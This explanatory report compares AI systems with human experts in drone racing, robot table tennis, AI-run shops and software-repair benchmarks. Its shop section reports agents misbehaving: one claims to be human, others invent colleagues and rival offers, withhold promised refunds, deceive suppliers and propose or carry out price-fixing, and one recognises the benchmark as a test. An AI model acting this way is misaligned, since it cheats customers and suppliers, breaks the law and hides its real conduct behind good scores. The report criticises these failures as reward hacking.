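1. A hundred simulated drones practised the course at the same time. They earned rewards for getting closer to the next gate, keeping it in view and flying smoothly, and lost reward for crashing. This took 50 minutes on one workstation.
2. A real drone flew the real course three times, for about 50 seconds in total, while a motion-capture system around the track recorded its exact position.
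3. The researchers compared these recordings with the simulator's predictions. Swift's estimate of its own position drifted during fast flight, and the drone did not accelerate exactly as the simulated one did.
4. They added both errors to the simulator and trained the policy there for a fifth as many steps as before.

The drift in position varied from one flight to the next, so the simulator generated random drift with the same statistical pattern. The acceleration errors were largely repeatable, so the simulator used the average acceleration error from the five most similar moments in the recordings.

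Less than a minute of real flight data made a large difference. In a simulation with realistic errors, three other methods that lacked the data could not complete a lap. They did better when the researchers gave them the same information about position errors that Swift had, but only Swift finished reliably.

### Swift against three champions

A professional pilot designed the 75-metre race course, which had seven gates. The first drone to complete three laps won. The human pilots had a week to practise, and their drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion as Swift's.

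| Opponent | Best-known title | Races won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 5 of 9 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | Two-time MultiGP International Open World Cup champion | 4 of 7 |
| Marvin Schaepper | Three-time Swiss champion | 6 of 9 |

Swift won 15 of 25 races. A racer only as good as its opponents would do at least that well about 21% of the time, so the wins alone are weak evidence that Swift was better. The lap times are stronger evidence that it was faster. Over hundreds of laps, Swift's times were lower on average than any pilot's and varied less, and its best race was half a second quicker than the best human race. The averages slightly overstate Swift's advantage, because the pilots chose on each lap whether to push for speed.

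Of Swift's ten defeats, four involved a collision with the opponent, four involved hitting a gate, and only two happened because Swift was slower. Swift could not detect the other drone and always flew for the fastest expected time, while a person with a safe lead would slow down to avoid a crash. Swift also had not learned to carry on after a crash, as people could if their drone still worked.

Swift had some physical advantages. It took 40 milliseconds to respond to what it sensed, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. At 22 metres per second, roughly the top speed on this course, a drone travels 0.9 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.8 metres in 220. Swift also had a motion sensor, while the pilots could not feel their drones accelerate. But the pilots' cameras sent 120 images per second, and Swift's sent only 30.

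Swift's developers also controlled the setting. They could install motion capture, collect data on the race track itself and keep the lighting constant. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that Swift might fail if the surroundings looked different from those in training. They also acknowledge that competitions usually limit access to the track and the drones.

### A track the researchers did not control

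The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League and the Drone Champions League held an autonomous drone racing competition in April 2025, with a million dollars in prize money. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues explain in *MonoRace* (2026) that the organisers supplied the drones and chose the track and the hall. The organisers also banned external tracking and did not let teams measure the track precisely. Each drone had one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) says the sensors were deliberately limited to test whether a drone could navigate at high speed mostly by sight.

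Fourteen AI teams took part, and the team from Delft University of Technology won the main event, a two-lap time trial for one drone at a time. Its system, MonoRace, also learned to fly in simulation. Swift's developers had used motion capture to measure their simulator's errors, but the Delft team could not. Instead, it varied the simulated drone's physical properties during training, mostly by 30 to 50%, so that the policy would still work if the real drone differed from the model. The network has only three layers of 64 neurons and sends commands directly to the motors 500 times per second.

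The team used the gates instead of a measuring system to recalibrate the drone's camera. Crashes and repairs often shifted the camera's angle slightly, which distorted the drone's estimate of its position. After a shift, they flew a cautious lap and calculated where the gates should have appeared in each image. They then adjusted the assumed camera angle until the calculated gates overlapped the gates in the images as closely as possible.

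The real drones also had problems that the simulator lacked. Hard turns and vibration exceeded the motion sensor's range, which gave the drone false readings and caused crashes. The team solved this by using accelerations predicted by its model of the drone whenever the readings became implausible. Camera cables bent in flight and touched other electronics, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images on ten recorded flights. The drone completed the course with half its images corrupted, but crashed when 75% were corrupted.

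The team flew the same policies in simulation and on the real track. Real completion times closely matched the simulated averages, but crash rates matched less well because the simulator left out many of the mistakes the drone made in judging its position from images. Each policy finished about 90% of its simulated runs. On the real track, the slowest and most reliable policy succeeded in 38 of 43 flights, while the one that won the time trial succeeded in five of seven. The team could therefore predict a policy's speed from simulation, but needed real flights to learn how often it would crash.

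### What the Delft win showed

The best AI drones then raced the best human pilots in a knockout tournament, with one two-lap race per round. The Delft drone beat three world-champion pilots in a row. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) reported that this was the first time an autonomous drone had beaten human champions in an international competition.

The recorded times make the Delft drone's win look less close. It finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59. Its opponents have no finishing time in either race, and neither side has one in the final. Human pilots who finished other races in the tournament took between 19.14 and 24.07 seconds, so both Delft times were much faster than any recorded human time. These pilots might have gone faster in a race they had to win on speed.

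Three races is also a small sample, since a drone only as good as its opponents would win all three one time in eight. Two other AI drones failed to finish their quarter-finals and lost to pilots who took more than 23 seconds, so the result reflects the best of fourteen systems rather than a typical one.

Even so, the Delft win is better evidence than Swift's that a racing drone can cope with conditions its developers did not choose. The organisers set the rules and recorded the times, and the hall had none of the equipment used to tune Swift. But the team practised on the track and adjusted its network between runs.

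### Minchan Kim's answer

In the next season's best-of-nine final, in January 2026, the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat a drone from TII Racing, the team of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, reports that Kim often let the AI drone take an early lead, flew carefully and waited for it to crash. Kim and the drone were level at four wins each when the drone clipped a gate in the ninth race and could not recover.

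A 5–4 score cannot show which of them was better, because a pilot who would win only 40% of races in the long run would still win a best-of-nine final about 27% of the time. But how Kim won is informative, because Kim's method targeted the weakness that caused most of Swift's defeats. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the TII team, said the team's drone was the fastest in the world that year and that the difference was Kim's ability to recover after a fall.

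Al Shehhi also said that unfamiliar lighting could confuse the camera, and that a nearby drone could disturb the sensors enough to make the AI lose control. The air from the AI's propellers disturbed Kim's drone too. In a race between four AI drones earlier that day, two hit gates almost immediately, another spun off course, and only one finished. The Delft drone also had trouble in the 2025 four-drone race, where it flew into another team's drone because it had no way to detect it. *On Your Own* (2025), a paper from the Technology Innovation Institute, had listed safe races between several humans and robots among the field's open problems.

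### How Ace plays table tennis

A table tennis robot has to respond to an opponent on every shot. The ball can travel faster than 20 metres per second and spin at 9,000 revolutions per minute. Spin curves its path and changes how it bounces off the table and the racket. A ball with heavy backspin, for example, falls more slowly and may bounce backwards. Many earlier robots ignored spin, or played amateurs with modified equipment that limited it.

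Ace, built by the research company Sony AI, measures spin directly. Nine cameras, each taking 200 images per second, locate the ball, and three other devices track its surface. Each device points an event camera through a telephoto lens (Hu, Schilling and colleagues, 2026, *Event-based Gaze Control System for Accurate Real-time Spin Estimation*). An event camera's pixels record changes in brightness as they happen instead of whole images at intervals, so there is little blur. Fast-moving mirrors keep the ball in view and the lens refocuses in about three milliseconds, so the camera can follow the logo printed on an ordinary ball. Ace needs three devices because the logo may face away from one of them.

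To calculate the spin, software tries different combinations of speed and axis of rotation. For each combination, it works out where on the ball every recorded change in brightness would have been at a single moment. The correct rotation lines up the changes and gives the sharpest picture of the logo. This search is too slow for a match, so the researchers used its results to train a neural network that makes a quick estimate, and a faster version of the search then refines it. The combined method has a delay of three milliseconds. In professional matches, its results differed from the slow search's by 8.8% in the rate of spin and 6.4 degrees in the axis.

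Sony AI's *Ace Research Project* explains that Ace separates the choice of shot from the movement that produces it. For each shot, the system picks a skill, such as aiming left with topspin, and varies its choices to be hard to predict. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then moves the arm and keeps adjusting the swing while the ball is in the air. The simulated rallies that trained this policy began with shots recorded from human play. In one real rally, the ball clipped the net and changed direction, but Ace returned it and won the point.

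The arm has eight joints, two that slide and six that rotate. It holds a racket and a small cup from which it tosses the ball to serve. Ace learns its serves separately. Software searches for fast, spinning serves in simulation. The researchers then try them on the real robot and discard those that fail.

### From elite amateurs to ranked professionals

*Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players with an Autonomous Robot* (Duerr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) reported Ace's first results in April 2026, a year after the matches. Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026) gives the scores. Ace won three of five matches against elite players, who had more than ten years of experience and trained for an average of 20 hours a week. It lost both matches against players from the Japanese professional league, though it won one game. According to SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*, Ace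 beat three of four new opponents in December 2025 and lost to one of the two professionals among them.

Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports a third set of matches, against eight current or recently ranked professionals. Each match was the best of three games, and most players played Ace more than once.

| Player | Date in 2026 | Best world ranking | Matches won by Ace | External umpires |
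|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | February 17 | 195 (women) | 100% | No |
| Shiomi | February 26 | 32 (women) | 75% | No |
| Ono | March 4 | 296 (men) | 0% | No |
| Shiomi | March 18 | 32 (women) | 100% | No |
| Okano | March 18 | 179 (men) | 100% | No |
| Kihara | March 25 | 13 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Ryuzaki | March 25 | 99 (men) | 33% | Yes |
| Igarashi | March 25 | 211 (men) | 50% | Yes |
| Hirano | April 21 | 5 (women) | 100% | Yes |

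Ace won at least one match against seven of the eight players. The company ran five of the nine contests in the table without outside umpires, so a wrong call on a close point could have affected those results. But Ace also won at least one match against each of the four players it faced under licensed umpires, and the only player who beat it every time did so in an internal test.

The table lists each player's best ranking, which in some cases dates from years earlier. Miu Hirano, an Olympic silver medallist, reached fifth in 2017 but was 31st at the time of the match. The highest-ranked player Ace had beaten was Miyuu Kihara, who was 26th.

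Hirano thought Ace could reach the top ten among women and about 50th among men. The results fit the first estimate better than the second. Ace won most or all of its matches against each of the women, but it lost every match to Ono, whose best ranking among men was 296th, and two out of three to Ryuzaki, once ranked 99th. Both results are consistent with Hirano's expectation that men with better serves or more power could break through the robot's defence.

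### How matches improved the simulator

*Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis* (Conti, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how Sony AI used recordings of 277 games to make Ace's simulator more accurate. The recordings contain about 58,000 flights of the ball, 25,000 bounces on the table and 11,000 hits by the robot's racket.

The usual formulas treat air resistance and the sideways or vertical push from spin as if each depended on a fixed constant. The recordings showed that these constants change with the ball's speed and spin, so the researchers fitted curves for them. The bounce needed a similar change. A table tennis ball is hollow and buckles when it lands hard, so it loses a larger share of its speed:

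rebound speed ÷ impact speed = 0.98 − 0.02 × impact speed

Both speeds are vertical and in metres per second. A ball that lands at 2 metres per second rebounds at 94% of that speed, while one that lands at 8 rebounds at 82%. The full model adds small corrections for the ball's direction and spin.

The ball's contact with the racket was the hardest part to model because the rubber has several layers and behaves differently in different places. The researchers used a formula for the main effect and trained a neural network to predict the formula's errors. The simulator phases out the network's corrections as shots become less like those in the recordings, because a network can make very inaccurate predictions about unfamiliar cases.

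To test the improved models, the researchers predicted where the ball would land after Ace hit it. The median error was 15 centimetres, compared with 37 for a widely used older model. Conti and colleagues describe this as the difference between merely returning the ball and being able to aim. A quarter of the predictions were still off by more than about 25 centimetres. Most of the remaining error came from the racket, especially when the ball struck near its edge or the raised logo on the rubber.

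### Why an opponent finds every error

A drone course has the same gates on every lap, so an error in the simulator only matters if it affects that route. In table tennis, the opponent chooses where the ball goes and how it spins. Suppose the simulator is badly wrong about one kind of serve, and Ace always misses it. If opponents use that serve on 2% of points, Ace loses 2% of points to the error. An opponent who notices this can use the serve every time they serve, which is half of all points.

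Table tennis is therefore a demanding test of a simulator, much as the ring attack was a demanding test of KataGo. A skilled player will look for the shots on which the simulator is worst, so good average accuracy is not enough. Sony AI also has to find stronger opponents to keep improving Ace, because only matches against professionals provide the data needed to simulate shots that weaker players cannot hit. The company added shots recorded in the 2025 matches to Ace's training.

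*Bridging the sim2real gap in the table tennis robot* (2026) describes another way to use real data. The robot's policy learns in simulation with the help of a program that predicts the ball's path. When the researchers move the policy to the real robot, they replace that program with one trained on recordings of real balls. The policy does not need retraining. With this method, the robot could keep up rallies with people.

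Ace improved between 2025 and 2026 partly because of better simulation. Sony AI also used larger neural networks, rewarded the policy for moving into position early, fitted stronger motors, removed more than 4 kilograms from the robot's base and cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 to 8.5 milliseconds. The company says most of the improvement came from retraining, but it did not test the changes one at a time against professionals. It is therefore unclear how much of Ace's rise from losing to professionals to beating them came from progress in AI rather than other changes to the robot.

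### Special sensors and unequal bodies

Ace tracks the game with twelve sensors, including three that measure spin with mirrors and telephoto lenses. Its opponents have to judge spin by eye, partly from the movement of the other player's racket. The humanoid robots at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 had no cameras of their own and relied on ten motion-capture cameras around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026). *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG* (Zhang, 2026) reports that twelve teams entered and that a team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence won the final 2–0. These robots played each other, so the result does not show how they compare with people.

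When a robot relies on equipment installed around the table, its success is weaker evidence of how well robots would work in a home or on a building site, which won't have that equipment. Drone racing has come to rely less on external equipment. Swift needed motion capture to tune its simulator, but the later Delft drone used only onboard equipment.

Robots' bodies are harder to equalise with humans' than their sensors are. Canaan and colleagues' conditions for a fair contest would rule out Ace's tirelessness. Hirano noticed that Ace moves early, stops and then hits, so its movements gave little clue to where the ball would go. It also shows no discouragement when behind, which removed the mind games that Hirano uses against people. Some physical differences favoured the humans. Ace could hit the ball about as fast as the professionals but could not produce their most extreme spin. Walia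 (2026), in *Table tennis robot defeats some of world’s best players*, adds that the professionals in the first matches exploited Ace's limited reach and speed and its trouble with deceptive shots.

### Opponents who had never met the machine

All eight professionals in the 2026 matches were playing Ace for the first time. Professional players normally study an opponent's past matches, and people who had time to experiment found ways to beat OpenAI Five and KataGo, so Ace's record might get worse as players learn how it plays.

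The results so far are mixed. Ryuzaki lost the first match 11–3, 11–2 and won the next two. Igarashi won the first match and then lost. Shiomi won one of four matches in February, then returned three weeks later and lost every match, although Sony AI may have improved Ace in the meantime. A few matches in one afternoon are not enough to settle the question. A public trial like OpenAI's, in which players could return as often as they liked, would be a better test, but a single robot can play only one person at a time.

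The drone pilots had more opportunity to adapt. Swift's opponents raced it seven to nine times each, and Kim had eight races to learn how the TII drone failed before the race that decided the final.

### What carries over to other physical work

The trained systems do not automatically transfer to new conditions. The racing policies learn to fly one course, and the Delft drone depends on square gates to locate itself. Bahnam and colleagues note that people adapt easily to gates of another shape without training.

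There is better evidence that methods carry over. Swift and MonoRace both used PPO, the learning algorithm OpenAI had used for Dota 2. The Delft drone's control network grew out of ESA research on steering spacecraft. ESA's researchers wanted to test the idea on something more accessible before using it in space. Their first networks, which copied mathematically perfect flights, worked in simulation but crashed real drones. Reinforcement learning solved the problem, and the researchers expect the lesson to be useful for spacecraft, which also behave differently in space than in simulation.

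Ace's method of measuring spin has also worked on balls from other sports. Hu and colleagues tested the slow version on baseballs, tennis balls, golf balls and table tennis balls, with an average error of 1.2% in the rate of spin and 1.5 degrees in the axis. A machine held each ball in place and spun it, so the test was much easier than following a pitch in a baseball game.

Most other claims about transfer are still hopes. In Delta's *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship*, the Delft team's leader says faster flight will be important for delivering blood samples and defibrillators and for finding people after disasters. 张 (2026), in the Chinese news report *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*, mentions robot vacuum cleaners and dockside cranes. *Bridging the sim2real gap in the table tennis robot* leaves extending its approach to other kinds of robot for future work. The nearest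 use may be in sport, since Hirano said top players could already practise with Ace.

Car racing shows that success with one vehicle does not guarantee success with another. The Abu Dhabi league also races driverless cars, which carry seven cameras, four radars and three laser scanners. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports that in 2024 the best car was 10 seconds slower than the professional driver Daniil Kvyat. In September 2026, more than a year after the Delft drone's win, Maher (2026) reported in *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit* that the cars were still a few seconds behind human pace. The cars and drones carry different sensors and move differently, so the comparison does not directly test whether the drones' methods would work on a car.

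Walia suggests that Ace's fast reactions could help robots work safely next to people in factories, where most robots now operate behind barriers. Duerr and colleagues also mention tasks that need fast, precise interaction with people. Fast reactions would help a robot avoid a worker who stepped into its path, but Ace and its opponents stay at opposite ends of a table, so their matches don't test whether it can avoid a person.

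## Running a shop: a simulated vending machine and real ones

Since 2025, AI agents have run small shops in simulation and in real life. Most of this work comes from Andon Labs, a start-up that built a simulated vending-machine business and then put agents in charge of real vending machines, a store and a café. The agents are scored on money, so anyone who can see the bank balance can check the score. As with robots, researchers can compare the simulation with the real thing, though a shop's customers are harder to simulate than the friction a robot encounters.

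### How the simulated business works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether a language model could keep doing a simple job for a long time. Each part of running a vending machine is easy, so a failure would probably mean the model had lost track of what it was doing.

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It can search the web, send and read email, check its bank balance and storeroom, and keep notes. To restock the machine, set prices or collect cash, it has to instruct a second AI agent, which stands in for a human worker. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

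The agent finds real wholesalers online and emails them, but a language model writes the replies, using real information about each company. Goods arrive a few days after an order.

The simulator uses a formula in place of customers. Each product has a reference price, a normal level of daily sales and a price elasticity, which sets how strongly sales respond to price. The simulator then adjusts sales for the weekday, season, weather and variety of products on offer, and adds random noise.

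Suppose an agent buys drinks for $1 each and normally sells ten a day at $2, and each 10% price rise cuts sales by 15% of the normal level. At $2, the agent makes a profit of $10 a day. At $2.20, it sells 8.5 drinks a day on average and makes $10.20, but at $2.60 it sells 5.5 and makes $8.80. The customers never haggle, and because they always follow the same rule, an agent can find the best price by experimenting.

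### Early results and a human baseline of one

In the first version, the score was the agent's net worth, which included unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model ran five times. For the human baseline, one person with no prior knowledge of the task played for five hours through a chat interface, with the same tools as the models.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
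| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Sonnet's results varied widely around its average, and its net worth grew in only three of its five runs. Failures usually began with a small misunderstanding about a delivery. The agent assumed that goods had arrived on the morning they were due, and the second agent then found nothing to load. In its shortest run, Sonnet could have solved this problem by waiting a few hours, but it declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving the account, it wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime.

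The comparison with the human is weak because the human did only one run, which lasted 67 simulated days, while o3-mini's runs averaged roughly 107. The human gained about $5 a day and o3-mini less than $4, so o3-mini finished ahead only because it had more time.

Counting unsold stock also made Sonnet's results look better. In its highest-scoring run, it kept ordering new products instead of restocking from its storeroom. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more than the original $500 in cash.

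### Version 2

Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and scores agents only on the money they have in the bank at the end. Epoch AI lists the other main additions as dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. Some suppliers offer one deal and then switch to a worse one, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark. Agents also pay $100 for every million tokens (words or pieces of words) they write.

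The best results in late September 2026 come from the leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
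| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

The averages cover five or six runs per model, and Opus 5's has a margin of error of about $2,100, so the order in the middle of the table is uncertain. The overall rise is still clear. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported that GPT-5.2 had made $3,591.

Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, four times Astra's score, but no person has earned that much in the simulation. The human comparison in version 2 is therefore more demanding than the one in version 1, but also more speculative.

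Newer models have not always done better. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7. Anthropic said it had removed a part of the model's training meant to teach business skills, and Petersson linked the drop to that change. If Petersson is right, earlier scores partly reflected practice at business, not just a general ability to stay on task.

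Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th in November. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the model identified the task as a test and recalled details of the demand formula from the original paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Contamination usually raises scores, but here knowledge of the test may have lowered the model's score by making it too cautious.

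### Claude's shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent nicknamed Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a small shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money in this first phase. Claudius quoted low prices without checking its costs, and gave away discounts and free items. Staff also talked it into selling tungsten cubes, which are small, very heavy blocks of metal, at a substantial loss. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

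Other office machines had similar trouble. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven, with total sales of more than $14,000. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly intervened.

One agent ran a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 with that credit. After someone asked whether the offer was affordable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the happy-hour orders.

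For Project Vend's second phase, Anthropic made several changes at once:

- It moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4, and later to Sonnet 4.5.
- It added records of customers and orders, and made the cost of each item always visible.
- It let Claudius use a web browser to compare suppliers, and collect payment before ordering.
- It told Claudius to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote.
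- It added an AI chief executive, called Seymour Cash, and a separate agent for custom clothing and other merchandise.

Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes. The clothing agent also helped, but the chief executive, Seymour Cash, probably did not. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Seymour Cash used the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

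Claudius was still easy to mislead. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such deals. Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to manipulate a machine in their newsroom. The machine started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. The reporters got it to give away all its stock, and it went bankrupt.

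### A store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In 2026, Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses. It gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude models, $100,000 and a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop, and told it to make a profit (KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

Luna chose the stock, set prices and hired staff. Between March 4 and June 22, the store made 512 sales worth $17,194, according to Petersson's talk. Running the AI cost $15,744, or 92% of that revenue, which left $1,450 for goods, wages and rent. The bank balance had fallen to $66,612, partly because of rent. By September it was about $60,000, according to the news site SFGate, cited in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

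People do much of the work in the store. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost like running the store alongside "an AI that has a checklist". The clerk called the AI, Luna, a "decent manager", even though it repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked the clerk to remove it.

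Luna also had trouble keeping track of its own decisions, the weakness that Vending-Bench was designed to detect. It fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

An agent running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro managed the café, which opened in Stockholm to heavy press coverage. In May, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described a strong start. But by early June the café had lost nearly $6,000 before fixed costs, having spent about $15,000 with suppliers and taken in only $9,000. The agent ordered too much, and when a customer claimed to have a 99% discount, the agent explained how to get a barista to apply it.

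Andon Labs then switched the café to GPT-5.5. The total loss stopped growing and shrank a little. GPT-5.5 was harder to fool, but it also refused free food to an influencer who offered to advertise the café to 17,000 followers, which Petersson thought might have been a good deal. When asked about the café's opening hours, it concluded that they were ideal because the café had made no sales outside them. Petersson warned that the two models' results are hard to compare, because Gemini had to deal with the unusual demand that followed the opening publicity.

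### Why the real shops did worse

Andon Labs attributes much of the office machines' poor performance to the agents' training as helpful chatbots, which led them to put pleasing customers ahead of profit. It also mentions poor long-term planning and judgment. Anthropic similarly suspects that many of Claudius's problems came from training to be helpful. Human customers can exploit this eagerness to please in a way that a formula simulating customers cannot.

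Neither an older model nor human help explains the gap. Claudius began on Sonnet 3.7, a newer model than the one that had beaten the human baseline in simulation. The real agents had people to rescue them from bad deals, and a person checked Claudius's purchases, yet they did worse than simulated agents working alone. The real and simulated agents also had a similar number of business days in which to go wrong, because a simulated run covers months of trading, even though it takes only five to ten hours and the real trials lasted much longer.

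Tools are a more plausible cause of the improvement. Claudius did better once it could see its costs and had to check its prices. But Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions together, and its staff were growing tired of pressing Claudius for deals, so we can't tell how much each change mattered.

The office customers were also unusual, because most worked at AI companies. Andon Labs recorded several attempts a day at each site to trick the agent. An ordinary office would probably be easier for the agent, but Andon Labs accepts some loss of realism in order to find more faults.

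Manipulation is a weaker explanation for the San Francisco store's losses. SFGate's reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. The store stocked board games, paperbacks and soap dispensers. Its main problems seem to be weak demand and high costs. Vending-Bench has no comparable rent or wages, and its demand formula guarantees some customers for a reasonably priced drink.

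A better test would change only one thing at a time. Andon Labs has begun copying a real business, including the agent's full history, into a simulation and running it from that point. It first did this with a radio station run by Gemini, where the agent had played a Nazi marching song at a listener's request. In 25 replays per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. The company could replay the café's 99% discount in the same way to see whether other models would have been fooled too.

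The simulation seems to have predicted the direction of progress. Petersson said the real vending machines hardly worked at first, more or less worked six months later, and then became too easy, which is why Andon Labs moved on to a café. Simulated scores also rose over this period. But too few models have run the same real business to show whether the simulation ranks them correctly.

### What profit measures

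Profit is a useful score because it summarizes hundreds of decisions in one number and has no fixed maximum. But it depends on what the accounts include. The café's published loss leaves out fixed costs, while the store's balance includes rent. A business that gets free help from its owner's staff also looks more profitable than it is.

Location and luck matter too. Andon Labs has only one store and one café. No human manager has run either with the same budget, so it is unclear how much of the store's losses came from Luna and how much from the premises or the business idea.

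Ranking agents by profit can also reward doing very little. On November 30, 2026, three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with no sales and an average loss of $89, so an agent that spent nothing would have beaten it. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page lists a business called Santa Picked Up with four sales and a loss of $177, so an agent that found customers could rank below one that found none. A trial of several months would be fairer, because new businesses usually spend money before they earn any.

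### When dishonesty pays

A bank balance also does not show how the agent made its money. In Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then decided not to pay, because "every dollar matters".

Vending-Bench Arena gives agents more opportunities to cheat, because several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a post by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five of these contests. The model wrote, "It's technically collusion, which is risky, but the payoff could be significant."

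In July 2026, three models were buying drinks at $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its price to $2.14 (Reece (2026)). This reduced its profit per bottle from 65 cents to 64 but made it the cheapest seller. TechFeed reported that Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. Opus 5 had also dealt dishonestly, including by inventing offers from rival suppliers, when it set what was then the record score for a model running alone (TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026)).

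This is a form of reward hacking if the benchmark is meant to find agents that could run a lawful business. A real company that fixed prices or withheld customers' refunds would risk fines, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. A simulation that leaves out these risks overstates how profitable dishonesty is.

Honest models do not necessarily score badly. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better and scored lower than earlier Claude models, but the loss of business training could explain the lower scores. GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 did not collude in September, and Sol still came close to the record. However, all three deceived suppliers, and Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

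Andon Labs therefore reads what the agents wrote as well as checking their final balances. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, similarly breaks performance down by type of decision and by site, on the grounds that final results show little about why an agent succeeded.

Even a close reading of simulated runs may not show how an agent would treat real people. Fable 5 considered skipping a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". In the office machines of 2025, nearly all the deception that Andon Labs found was meant to please customers. Agents invented tools and colleagues, and they also lost money by being too generous. Those were older models, so the contrast may reflect changes in training as well as the difference between simulated and real customers.

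## Software repair: passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

A program can pass its tests and still be badly written. Researchers can study this problem in software repair because open-source projects already check most fixes in two ways. Automated tests check whether the program behaves as intended. Then the project's maintainers, the programmers responsible for its code, read the fix and decide whether to accept it.

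SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of software repair, uses only the automated tests.

### How a bug report becomes a task

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where users can report problems (issues) and propose changes (pull requests). When maintainers approve a pull request, they merge it into the project.

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this history into test tasks. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, and dropped the task if no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

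One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. A user had reported that Django accepted usernames ending in an invisible line break. The model receives this report and a copy of the code from before the repair, and has to edit the code. It does not see the human fix or the tests. The grader then applies the model's changes and runs two sets of tests:

- Tests that failed on the old code and passed after the human fix. Here, such a test might try a username with a line break at the end.
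- Tests that passed both before and after the human fix, which check that the model has not broken anything else.

The model gets credit only if every test in both sets passes. A typical task had 51 tests of the second kind.

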